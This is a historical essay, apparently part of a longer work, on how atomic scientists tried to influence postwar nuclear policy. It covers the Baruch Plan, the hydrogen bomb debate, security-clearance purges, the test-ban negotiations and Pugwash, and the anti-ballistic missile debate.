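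Civilian custody of the weapons did not last. Under Truman the Commission kept almost the whole stockpile, because officials feared that the military might use the bombs too soon. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the armed forces held nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onwards. Congress did not need to change the law, since section 6 already let the President order the weapons delivered. The armed forces still could not use them without his authority, but that rule does not come from the Act, which contains nothing about use. The FAS's claim that the Act kept the arsenal under civilian control is true of Truman's years but only partly true after them.

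Congress kept the Restricted Data category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and it is still law, though the Commission no longer exists. At its first meeting, in November 1946, the Commission adopted the Manhattan Project's declassification system rather than loosening the old rules.

The Atomic Energy Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, had hoped to run a fairly liberal programme, but he had powerful enemies in Congress and the armed forces. By the spring of 1948 he had also lost some allies. Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, sent him an angry letter, which Hewlett and Duncan quote in *Atomic Shield*. Ridenour thought the Commission's leaders were afraid of doing anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces".

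## The view that the atomic scientists lost what mattered most

The atomic scientists had organised mainly to prevent an arms race through international control, and few had done so for the sake of a civilian commission. Sceptics argue that they won a dispute over how Americans would run their own atomic programme but failed to prevent the arms race. The simplest evidence is the number of bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

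The sceptics are right about the outcome, but the scientists did have some influence. For a few months in 1946 the American government considered a plan for international control that a physicist had largely drafted. The scientists had got their main demand into official policy, though they gained almost nothing from it.

### A plan to own the uranium

Physicists had raised the idea before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt and urged each to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling it. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

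Officials were more receptive by the end of 1945. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (separate from the American commission of the same name). In January Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out what the United States should propose there. Acheson's committee, which included Bush, Conant and Groves, assigned the study to five consultants. David Lilienthal, then head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, which also included Oppenheimer and three company executives.

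Zaidi and Dafoe write that the other consultants knew little or nothing about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them the physics and then led the drafting. That description is probably unfair to Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric, who had both worked on the Manhattan Project. But Oppenheimer was the only physicist in the group, and he brought many of the movement's ideas to it. The consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) on 16 March 1946. Most people call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

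The consultants first tried to find a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work. Peaceful and military programmes use the same plants for much of the way from the mine to the bomb, so inspectors would have to find out what the operators of a lawful plant intended to do. The consultants quoted an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. They doubted that able people would take such a job, because it offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting. The consultants had help from a technical committee under the War Department, apparently the one that had taken over the movement's own studies of inspection.

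The consultants proposed international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and production plants, and do all research on atomic explosives. With licences and light supervision, governments and companies could still do work the consultants considered safe, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors.

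The Authority's ownership would make cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would itself be a violation, whatever the miners planned to do with the ore. The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse by having the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would gain no great lead over the rest.

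The plan had a technical weakness in its reliance on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope to make the fuel useless for bombs. The consultants hoped this would let countries safely run power reactors. They admitted that a determined government could reverse the process with a large effort, but estimated that turning the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons would take two or three years. Groves and several scientists attacked the idea within weeks. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the idea misguided and think people could plausibly have seen this at the time. Denaturing was one of the few points on which the drafters could claim special authority, and they had relied on it too heavily.

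The consultants also did not say what would happen to the existing American bombs. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. This could reassure Americans but was unlikely to reassure the Soviet government.

### What Baruch changed

Two days after the consultants finished, Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, attributes the choice mainly to Baruch's standing with Congress. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. The consultants declined to keep working under him, partly to be free to criticise him. Baruch's associate John Hancock did not want them anyway. He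 thought scientists were "unbending and calculating" in their own field and carried the habit into politics.

Baruch said that he would not be a mere "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. On 14 June, in a speech that Williams (2005) quotes, he told the United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His plan differed from the report's in several ways. It called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could block with its Security Council veto. Private industry would keep much of the mining and refining, under inspection or licence.

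Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then abandon the scheme before giving up much. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, said at the time that the Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its research had gone or how much uranium it had. The United States wanted to learn both before deciding whether to go ahead with the scheme.

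Oppenheimer and others thought that Baruch's changes had ruined the plan. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the dispute over the veto was pointless, because the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a UN veto could not stop other countries from fighting. Wellerstein, however, thinks many of the changes look astute now, because later arms control has repeatedly had the same trouble with violations and inspections. The criticism and the defence are compatible, since Baruch was right that a treaty needed an answer to cheating, but abolishing the veto was a poor answer, and he talked about it so much in public that he could hardly give it up.

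Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal on 19 June, and it reversed the order of steps in the American plan. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have disarmed first and relied on Stalin to police the Soviet Union. Historians generally believe the Soviet government did not expect anyone to accept the proposal and put it forward largely as propaganda.

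Neither government slowed its own programme while it negotiated. In July the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of the world's press. By September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. Five days later the United Nations commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). A control scheme without the Soviet Union was useless, so the abstention was enough to defeat it. In its history of the period, the Department of Energy calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". Oppenheimer seems to have agreed, since by the middle of that year he was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. The negotiators formally admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949.

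### Why influence over the plan was not enough

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The deepest was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet mines and plants were, and so what to bomb. It would also have opened a closed society to foreigners. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

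American leaders were not very committed either. Groves kept telling them that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, so an arms race seemed remote. By April 1946 the Army had discharged nearly seven million people, and the bomb was starting to look like a substitute for troops.

The scientists could also lobby only the American side. As Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) note in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, no Soviet scientists were calling for international control in the 1940s, and the designers of the Soviet bomb were loyal to the regime. An American physicist could telephone a senator about the May-Johnson bill, but there was no equivalent in Moscow.

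The scientists made mistakes of their own. Zaidi and Dafoe describe them as reactive, and unprepared for the spy story of February 1946 and for Baruch's appointment. They had little access to the people around Truman. Oppenheimer had damaged his standing in October 1945 by telling Truman that scientists had blood on their hands, and Truman afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist". George Kennan, the diplomat who did much to shape American policy towards Moscow, met members of the movement in the summer of 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

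The campaign over domestic law also took up the scientists' time. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into civilian control than into analysing their government's plans for international control. The timing supports his finding, since Baruch and Gromyko made their proposals in June, when the scientists were trying to get the McMahon bill through the House. Drueding describes international control as the goal the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue.

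But if the failure really was overdetermined, better tactics would have changed little. More pressure on Truman might have produced a fairer American offer, perhaps presented by someone other than Baruch, but Stalin would very probably have refused that too. The deadlock is therefore weak evidence that scientists generally lack political influence, and better evidence that the atomic scientists chose an aim no group of American citizens could have achieved.

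The historian Paul Boyer makes a harsher charge in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985). He argues that the scientists tried to frighten the public into supporting international control, and that when control failed, the fear remained and helped build support for a larger arsenal. Polls from September 1945 show how this could happen. About 90 per cent of Americans thought the United States could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, as the scientists had been telling them, but about 70 per cent still did not want to share it. Boyer's argument is plausible but hard to prove, since Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe would have frightened Americans anyway.

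### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and several others began pressing for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb releases energy by fusing light nuclei and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The American Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start such a programme. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against it.

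Part of their case was technical. Nobody yet knew how to make such a weapon, although they thought there was a better than even chance of producing one within five years if enough talented people worked on it. It would also compete with ordinary atomic bombs for reactor capacity. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons as such, and in the same report they recommended producing more material for atomic bombs.

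The rest of their case was moral and political. Six members, among them Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the weapon might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. Such a pledge avoided the problem that had defeated Baruch, because a country could probably not perfect a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and others could detect a test from outside its borders. If a country cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

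The commissioners sided with the panel by three votes to two, with Lilienthal in the majority. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb, and so did Brien McMahon, the scientists' great ally in 1946. Harold Urey, who had helped lead the movement against May-Johnson, also supported it. Truman referred the matter to Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By most accounts Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and said that this left the United States no choice. He announced the same day that work would go ahead.

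Scientists outside the government had barely had a chance to take part. The advice was secret, and most of what the public knew came from press leaks and from a careless remark on television in November by Senator Edwin Johnson, of the May-Johnson bill. On 4 February, four days after Truman's announcement, twelve physicists including Hans Bethe issued a statement at a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York. They said that no nation had the right to use such a bomb, however righteous its cause. They did not ask Truman to reverse his decision, but they asked the United States to pledge never to use the bomb first, a pledge it has never made.

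That spring the Atomic Energy Commission ordered *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, and had 3,000 printed copies burnt. Secrecy of the kind Congress had written into the Act of 1946 now limited what the best-informed critics could tell everyone else.

Neither the advice nor the statement achieved what it asked for. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later. People still disagree about whether restraint would have worked. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because its atomic bombs were already powerful enough to deter an attack while it caught up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would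 have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued the Soviet program. York's argument can hold even if Sakharov was right, because York claimed only that waiting carried little risk, but the hope that Fermi and Rabi placed in a pledge looks much weaker in light of Sakharov's account.

The eight advisers had better access than any association ever did, but Truman quickly overruled them. The May-Johnson bill was public and had to pass Congress, whereas Truman could decide about the bomb alone. The armed forces also wanted the bomb, and the people who knew most could not speak in public.

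### Loyalty, clearances and money

By then the movement was too damaged to run another campaign like that of 1945, and some of the damage came from inside. In the summer of 1946, according to Drueding, the National Committee on Atomic Information fired its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee gave other reasons, but FBI documents show that it wanted to remove any possible Communist influence. Members also began to receive memos instructing them to separate their political opinions from scientific facts, which most of them had refused to do when Compton asked in 1945.

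From 1947, scientists with left-wing connections had growing trouble getting security clearances, the permission they needed for secret work. Clearances were an effective means of control because the government did not have to prove a crime. It could leave a case open for months because of an old friendship or a petition, and the scientist could not do the job in the meantime. Even the rumour of an inquiry had an effect. Zaidi and Dafoe report that scientists' support for international control fell in 1946 when they heard that the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for Communists, would investigate people at Oak Ridge.

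The best-known case was that of Edward Condon, McMahon's former adviser, who now directed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In March 1948 the House committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security" but produced no evidence of spying. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that summer, and in September Truman attacked the committee's methods in a speech to scientists, with Condon on the platform. Condon had about as much support as anyone could hope for, but he still could not escape the accusation. He left the Bureau for industry in 1951. In 1954 he regained his clearance, lost it again within months, and stopped trying to get it back.

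Scientists also depended on the government for money. By about 1950 the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all the federal funds for physics research in universities. In 1949 newspapers reported that Hans Freistadt, a graduate student in North Carolina and an open Communist, held one of the Commission's fellowships. His work was not secret, but Congress responded by requiring an FBI investigation of every fellow. It is hard to know how many scientists kept quiet to protect a grant, because few would have written it down. Many scientists had also come to support American policy sincerely, especially after the Korean War began in June 1950.

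The Oppenheimer case of 1954 showed that eminent advisers were vulnerable as well. In December 1953 Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the Commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which the Army had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. But Nichols also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and afterwards. After a hearing of nearly four weeks, a board found Oppenheimer loyal but advised, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The Commission then voted four to one not to restore it.

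The Commission's majority said it had relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his opinions about the bomb. Many physicists did not believe this, and they had good reason to doubt it, given the charge sheet. A scientist who read it could conclude that honest advice might one day count as evidence of disloyalty. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Department of Energy vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

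The Federation of American Scientists shrank over the same years. Lawrence Wittner, in *Nuclear Protest Movements*, writes that all the independent disarmament groups steeply declined in membership and influence as the Cold War advanced. Drueding writes that financial and political troubles had essentially shut the movement down by 1950. This is slightly overstated, since the Federation's chapters carried on through the decade. But its tiny national office had little else to rely on when members drifted away.

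Historians weigh the causes differently. Jessica Wang, in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), credits the atomic scientists with building "influence in excess of their numbers" in the autumn of 1945. She argues that anticommunism then narrowed what scientists could safely say, and that the Federation turned from public campaigns to quiet help for individuals in trouble. This saved some careers but left the loyalty system largely unchallenged. Wittner puts more weight on the public, which grew more hawkish and often confused the independent groups with Communist-led ones.

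Repression did not cause the movement's defeat on international control. The talks had failed by early 1947, before the attack on Condon and most of the clearance cases. Wang's account better explains why the movement later put up so little organised resistance to the hydrogen bomb.

### What outlived the defeat

Defenders of the movement reply that its ideas had more success than its campaign. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that although the first attempt at control failed, governments eventually agreed to limit nuclear tests and the spread of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspects nuclear plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept the Agency's inspections. Wellerstein remarks that the Acheson-Lilienthal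 scheme was not far from this treaty, except that it would have allowed no country to have nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and obliges them only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects national programmes, a method that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had unanimously judged inadequate by itself. On the first test, the outcome matched part of what the scientists had asked for but left out the part that would have stopped the arms race.

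The scientists can claim less credit if the Agency and the treaty would have come about without them. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the Agency in December 1953, the month Oppenheimer received his charges, partly to show the United States in a peaceful light. The two superpowers agreed on the treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the Soviet Union especially did not want West Germany to have it. They would probably have reached a similar agreement without the Federation's 1946 campaign. The scientists can claim more credit for the contents of these arrangements. In Eisenhower's first version, governments would hand over fissionable material to an international agency for safekeeping, which recalls the Authority. Inspectors still follow the material from plant to plant, much as the consultants said would be necessary.

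Wittner also claims that the movement's vivid descriptions of nuclear war helped to stigmatise the bomb and made it harder for any government to use one again. Deterrence could explain why none has, but it is a weaker explanation for the years before the Soviet Union had many bombs to retaliate with. The United States did not use atomic weapons in Korea in 1950, for instance. It had military as well as moral reasons for this, so Wittner's claim is reasonable but unproven.

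The institutions have lasted best. The Agency still carries out inspections, and in 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. In 1963 President John Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. But the treaty came 22 years after the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. In that time Britain, France and China tested bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union built more than 30,000 warheads between them.

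## The view that expert advice and contacts across borders achieve more

When Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, the atomic scientists had neither a working movement nor a secure place in government. Nine years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test, which physicists had worked on at almost every stage. In 1972 the two superpowers signed another treaty that nearly banned defences against long-range missiles, as a group of American scientists had urged for most of a decade. Some political scientists conclude that scientists achieve more as trusted experts, advising their own governments and talking privately to colleagues on the other side, than by campaigning.

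American scientists regained influence largely because of Sputnik. After the Soviet satellite's launch in October 1957, Eisenhower brought leading researchers into the White House through a new President's Science Advisory Committee. According to Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi used their new positions to push Eisenhower towards a ban on nuclear tests. Both had opposed the hydrogen bomb a few years earlier, without success.

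### Experts who tell governments what they want

Political scientists call a group like this an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines one as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain". Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They need not come from one discipline or belong to any organisation, and some may be officials. Unlike the Federation of American Scientists, an epistemic community may have no formal membership or programme.

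In Haas's theory, governments usually know what they want and argue about how to get it, but on some technical questions officials cannot tell where their country's interest lies. Haas's examples are how to avert nuclear destruction and how to respond to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Officials then turn to experts who can tell them what each policy would probably lead to, and by answering, the experts help decide what the government wants. If the experts also get posts in ministries or international bodies, their ideas can outlast the crisis that made officials listen. Officials in one country may then persuade those in another.

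Haas thought experts could do this only in some settings, and he accepted that the balance of power between states strongly limits how far governments follow their advice. One contributor to the special issue, John Ikenberry, studied the economists who planned the post-war monetary system and found that their agreement mattered only in areas removed from ordinary politics.

Later researchers tried to work out when experts succeed. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, takes five conditions from Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*:

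- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to the people who decide, and understand what those people and their rivals are likely to do.
- The field has "policy field coherence". This means that it has respected numerical data, that it concerns natural or technical systems more than social ones, and that the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts get in early, while people are still settling the terms of the debate, or work on its technical parts.
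- They are credible, and more united and certain than their competitors.

Cross condensed the list from other people's case studies, several of them about the European Union. It summarizes what seemed to matter in those cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Cross also hypothesizes that experts who have trained and worked together can settle their differences privately and present a single position.

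Cross sets out several objections from critics. David Toke and Ronald Krebs think scholars exaggerate how easily experts reach the people in power. Krebs also asks whether experts simply reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts have to join political coalitions, and then bargain like everyone else. It is also easy to look back at a successful policy and find experts who had favoured it. The studies in Haas's volume tried to guard against this by comparing officials' beliefs over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not.

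### Fallout, signatures and baby teeth

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini showered radioactive debris on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The public, which had mostly thought of nuclear weapons as a danger in some future war, began to worry about the tests themselves. The debris included strontium-90, which the body takes up much as it does calcium. The strontium fell on grass, passed into cows' milk, and settled in children's bones and teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission maintained that the doses were too small to matter, while other scientists expected thousands of extra cancers and birth defects around the world. Nobody could settle the argument by direct observation, because cancers caused by fallout look the same as other cancers.

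Linus Pauling, who had sat on Einstein's Emergency Committee, tried to settle the question by collecting scientists' signatures. In May 1957 he drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. The biologist Barry Commoner helped him, as did Edward Condon, who had moved to Washington University in St. Louis after giving up on his security clearance. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists. *Nuclear Protest Movements* puts the final count at 11,000 from 49 nations, including 2,875 from the United States. The list was impressive, but most of the signers had no special knowledge of radiation and health, so it was evidence of how many scientists were worried but couldn't prove them right. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped collect the signatures, and he refused.

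In 1958 Commoner and several colleagues also joined other St. Louis residents in founding a Committee for Nuclear Information, which published facts about fallout and took no official position on a test ban. That December the committee began collecting baby teeth, and it eventually gathered about 320,000. Baby teeth take up strontium as they form, around the time of birth, and retain it. When a tooth falls out six or seven years later, a laboratory can measure how much strontium the child absorbed as a baby.

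The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. Later measurements found about fifty times as much in the teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950. This fiftyfold rise could not have been a reason for the treaty of 1963, though popular accounts sometimes cite it as one, because children born that year still had those teeth in 1968. Senators who considered the treaty could have seen only the smaller, earlier increase. The survey probably had more effect by collecting teeth, which brought the subject into thousands of homes before there was much to report.

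### The physicists go to Geneva

Fallout gave governments a reason to stop testing, but a ban raised the problem of cheating, which had helped defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how Eisenhower proposed to deal with this by having scientists from both sides agree on a way to detect tests before the diplomats began. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first dismissed the idea as a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted it in May 1958.

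The American team was a compromise. It included an opponent of a test ban (Ernest Lawrence), a moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a chairman, James Fisk, whom officials considered neutral. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said the team would treat detection as "a purely scientific technical matter". In July and August, experts from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva for 30 sessions. They found underground tests the hardest to detect, and had seismic records from only one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. Even so, they agreed that a workable control system was feasible. Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October, and by early November all three nuclear powers had stopped testing.

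This is about as close as the period comes to Haas's model, and it lasted roughly two months. In October the United States had run another series of tests, five of which gave useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded from these that small underground explosions were considerably harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet government resisted reopening the question for most of 1959, then sent its experts back to Geneva in November.

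The two delegations now disagreed about nearly everything. One dispute concerned how strong a signal an explosion of a given size would produce. If *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons, the Americans fitted their data with

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes, and preferred

*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but differ for smaller bombs. At one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this gap of about half a unit made a great difference to anyone trying to tell a secret test from an earthquake. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, and the Soviet experts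 said 3,000 in their final report.

They also argued about whether a country could hide a test. Scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, had calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviet side replied that a cavity would make little difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Another dispute was whether the American Benioff seismograph was good enough, and Barth found that no Soviet scientist defended it and no American criticised it.

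Krebs's doubt about experts fits the 1959 meeting well. Both governments had briefed their scientists beforehand, and each delegation found in the data roughly what its government needed. But Bethe's conduct suggests that the Americans were not only serving the ban's opponents. He badly wanted a test ban, yet he argued in Geneva that the cavity theory was sound. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* calls the factor of 300 an exaggeration by opponents of a ban. When the United States tried the method in a salt cavity in Mississippi in 1966, the signal fell by a factor of about 70, which was still enough to worry a treaty inspector.

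### Pugwash and the treaty of 1963

Scientists also met with less official supervision. In 1955 Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appealed to the great powers to halt the arms race, and in July 1957 a small group of scientists from both blocs met to discuss it in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos during the war when it became clear that Germany had no bomb, kept the conferences going for decades. People were supposed to attend as individuals, not for their governments. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, call the first meeting a rare channel between scientists of East and West.

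The Pugwash scientists made their most concrete contribution to the test ban in London in September 1962, a year after the moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Three American and three Soviet participants suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations ("black boxes") in each other's countries, so that monitoring would require fewer visits by foreigners. In December Khrushchev accepted a few black boxes and offered two or three inspections a year.

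President Kennedy wanted eight to ten on-site inspections a year under a test ban, and later seven. Khrushchev had understood from conversations with American officials and scientists that three would be enough, and had persuaded his colleagues to accept that number. The Americans denied having promised this, and Khrushchev was furious, believing they had tricked him. Informal talks had helped to bring the two sides closer, but nobody had kept an agreed record of what anyone said.

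The journalist Norman Cousins helped to calm Khrushchev. Cousins edited the *Saturday Review* and had helped to found SANE, the largest American campaign against testing. Allen Pietrobon (2016) used White House recordings and other new documents to show that Cousins twice visited Khrushchev as Kennedy's emissary, in 1962 and 1963. His part was small, but Pietrobon thinks historians have wrongly overlooked it. His case complicates the view that quiet contacts achieve more than campaigns, because he was doing both.

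In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a treaty that would leave out underground tests and therefore need no inspectors. Negotiators finished it in under two weeks, and the three powers signed it on 5 August. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bridger credits Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, with a key part in getting it ratified.

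The treaty met the scientists' demand on fallout, but Pauling's signers and most of the Pugwash scientists had wanted to end all testing to slow the arms race. Instead the superpowers moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Spector reports in *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin* that nine Pugwash leaders were still asking for a permanent ban on all nuclear explosions when Bush and Yeltsin met almost thirty years later. Governments agreed on a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force.

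The tests the treaty banned remain banned for its signatories. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

It is harder to say who brought the treaty about. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had badly frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kennedy hoped a ban would hinder China, and he won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising them a vigorous programme of underground tests. Lawrence Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements* gives much of the credit for both the moratorium and the treaty to public protest around the world. By the early 1960s SANE had about 25,000 members, and Women Strike for Peace was also picketing and lobbying. The Federation of American Scientists played a minor part by comparison. In its *Public Interest Report* (2016), Freeman Dyson recalls a meeting that opened with members suggesting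 ways to make the public more enthusiastic about the ban.

Wittner is probably right that the atmospheric tests stopped because of the protest, since military planners had no strong reason of their own to give them up. But the protesters depended on scientists to tell them that there was strontium in the milk, so it makes little sense to ask whether the experts or the protesters achieved more on fallout.

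The treaty's scope is weaker evidence for Cross's argument about unity than it first appears. Scientists broadly agreed that fallout existed and could be measured, and governments banned the tests that caused most of it. Scientists disagreed about seismic detection, and governments left underground tests out of the ban. But underground testing continued even as seismologists became much better at detecting explosions over the next twenty years. Physics Today notes that Soviet officials had feared the American demand for a large quota of inspections, and the weapons laboratories on both sides still had plenty they wanted to test. The experts' disagreement in 1959 gave both governments a respectable reason to keep testing underground, which they would have been reluctant to give up anyway.

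### Defending against missiles

The second case concerns the anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, a defensive weapon meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Many American scientists came to think that a nationwide ABM system would be worse than useless. An attacker could overwhelm it cheaply with decoys and extra warheads. If it did work, it could tempt its owner to strike first, because it might stop the few missiles the victim had left to fire back. The other side would foresee this and build more missiles. On this reasoning, both countries were safer if neither could defend itself against missiles.

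The argument had some success in private. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build one. They all said no. That September his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, argued against such a system in a speech, but ended by announcing a smaller one, called Sentinel, to defend against China. Johnson had to satisfy Congress and the Joint Chiefs, and an election was coming. Few advisers have been so senior or so unanimous, yet they only got the system reduced.

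Critics then made their case in public. In March 1968 Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the system. When the Army chose sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, residents learned from local scientists that the interceptors would carry nuclear warheads, and many objected to having them nearby. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved it away from the cities, mainly to protect American missile silos.

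That spring several men who had advised presidents told Senate committees that Nixon was wrong. They included Bethe, Herbert York, the former weapons-laboratory director, and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had been Eisenhower's science adviser. One of their objections was that Safeguard depended on a few large radars, which were easier to destroy than the silos they protected. Other experts disagreed. One of them, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, said the critics had miscalculated how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack. At his request, a committee of the Operations Research Society of America later examined the dispute and found that the critics had made most of the mistakes.

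On 6 August 1969 the Senate divided 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop spending on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it. A milder amendment lost by 51 to 49. Senators had very rarely come so close to refusing a president a major weapon. The scientists deserve some of the credit, since they made it respectable to doubt the Pentagon on a technical question. The Vietnam War also contributed, because it had made many senators doubt the Pentagon more generally. But Nixon had won, and construction began.

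### How the argument reached Moscow

Three years later Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country to defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, but not its whole territory. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. The scientists, who had narrowly lost to Nixon in the Senate, got most of what they wanted.

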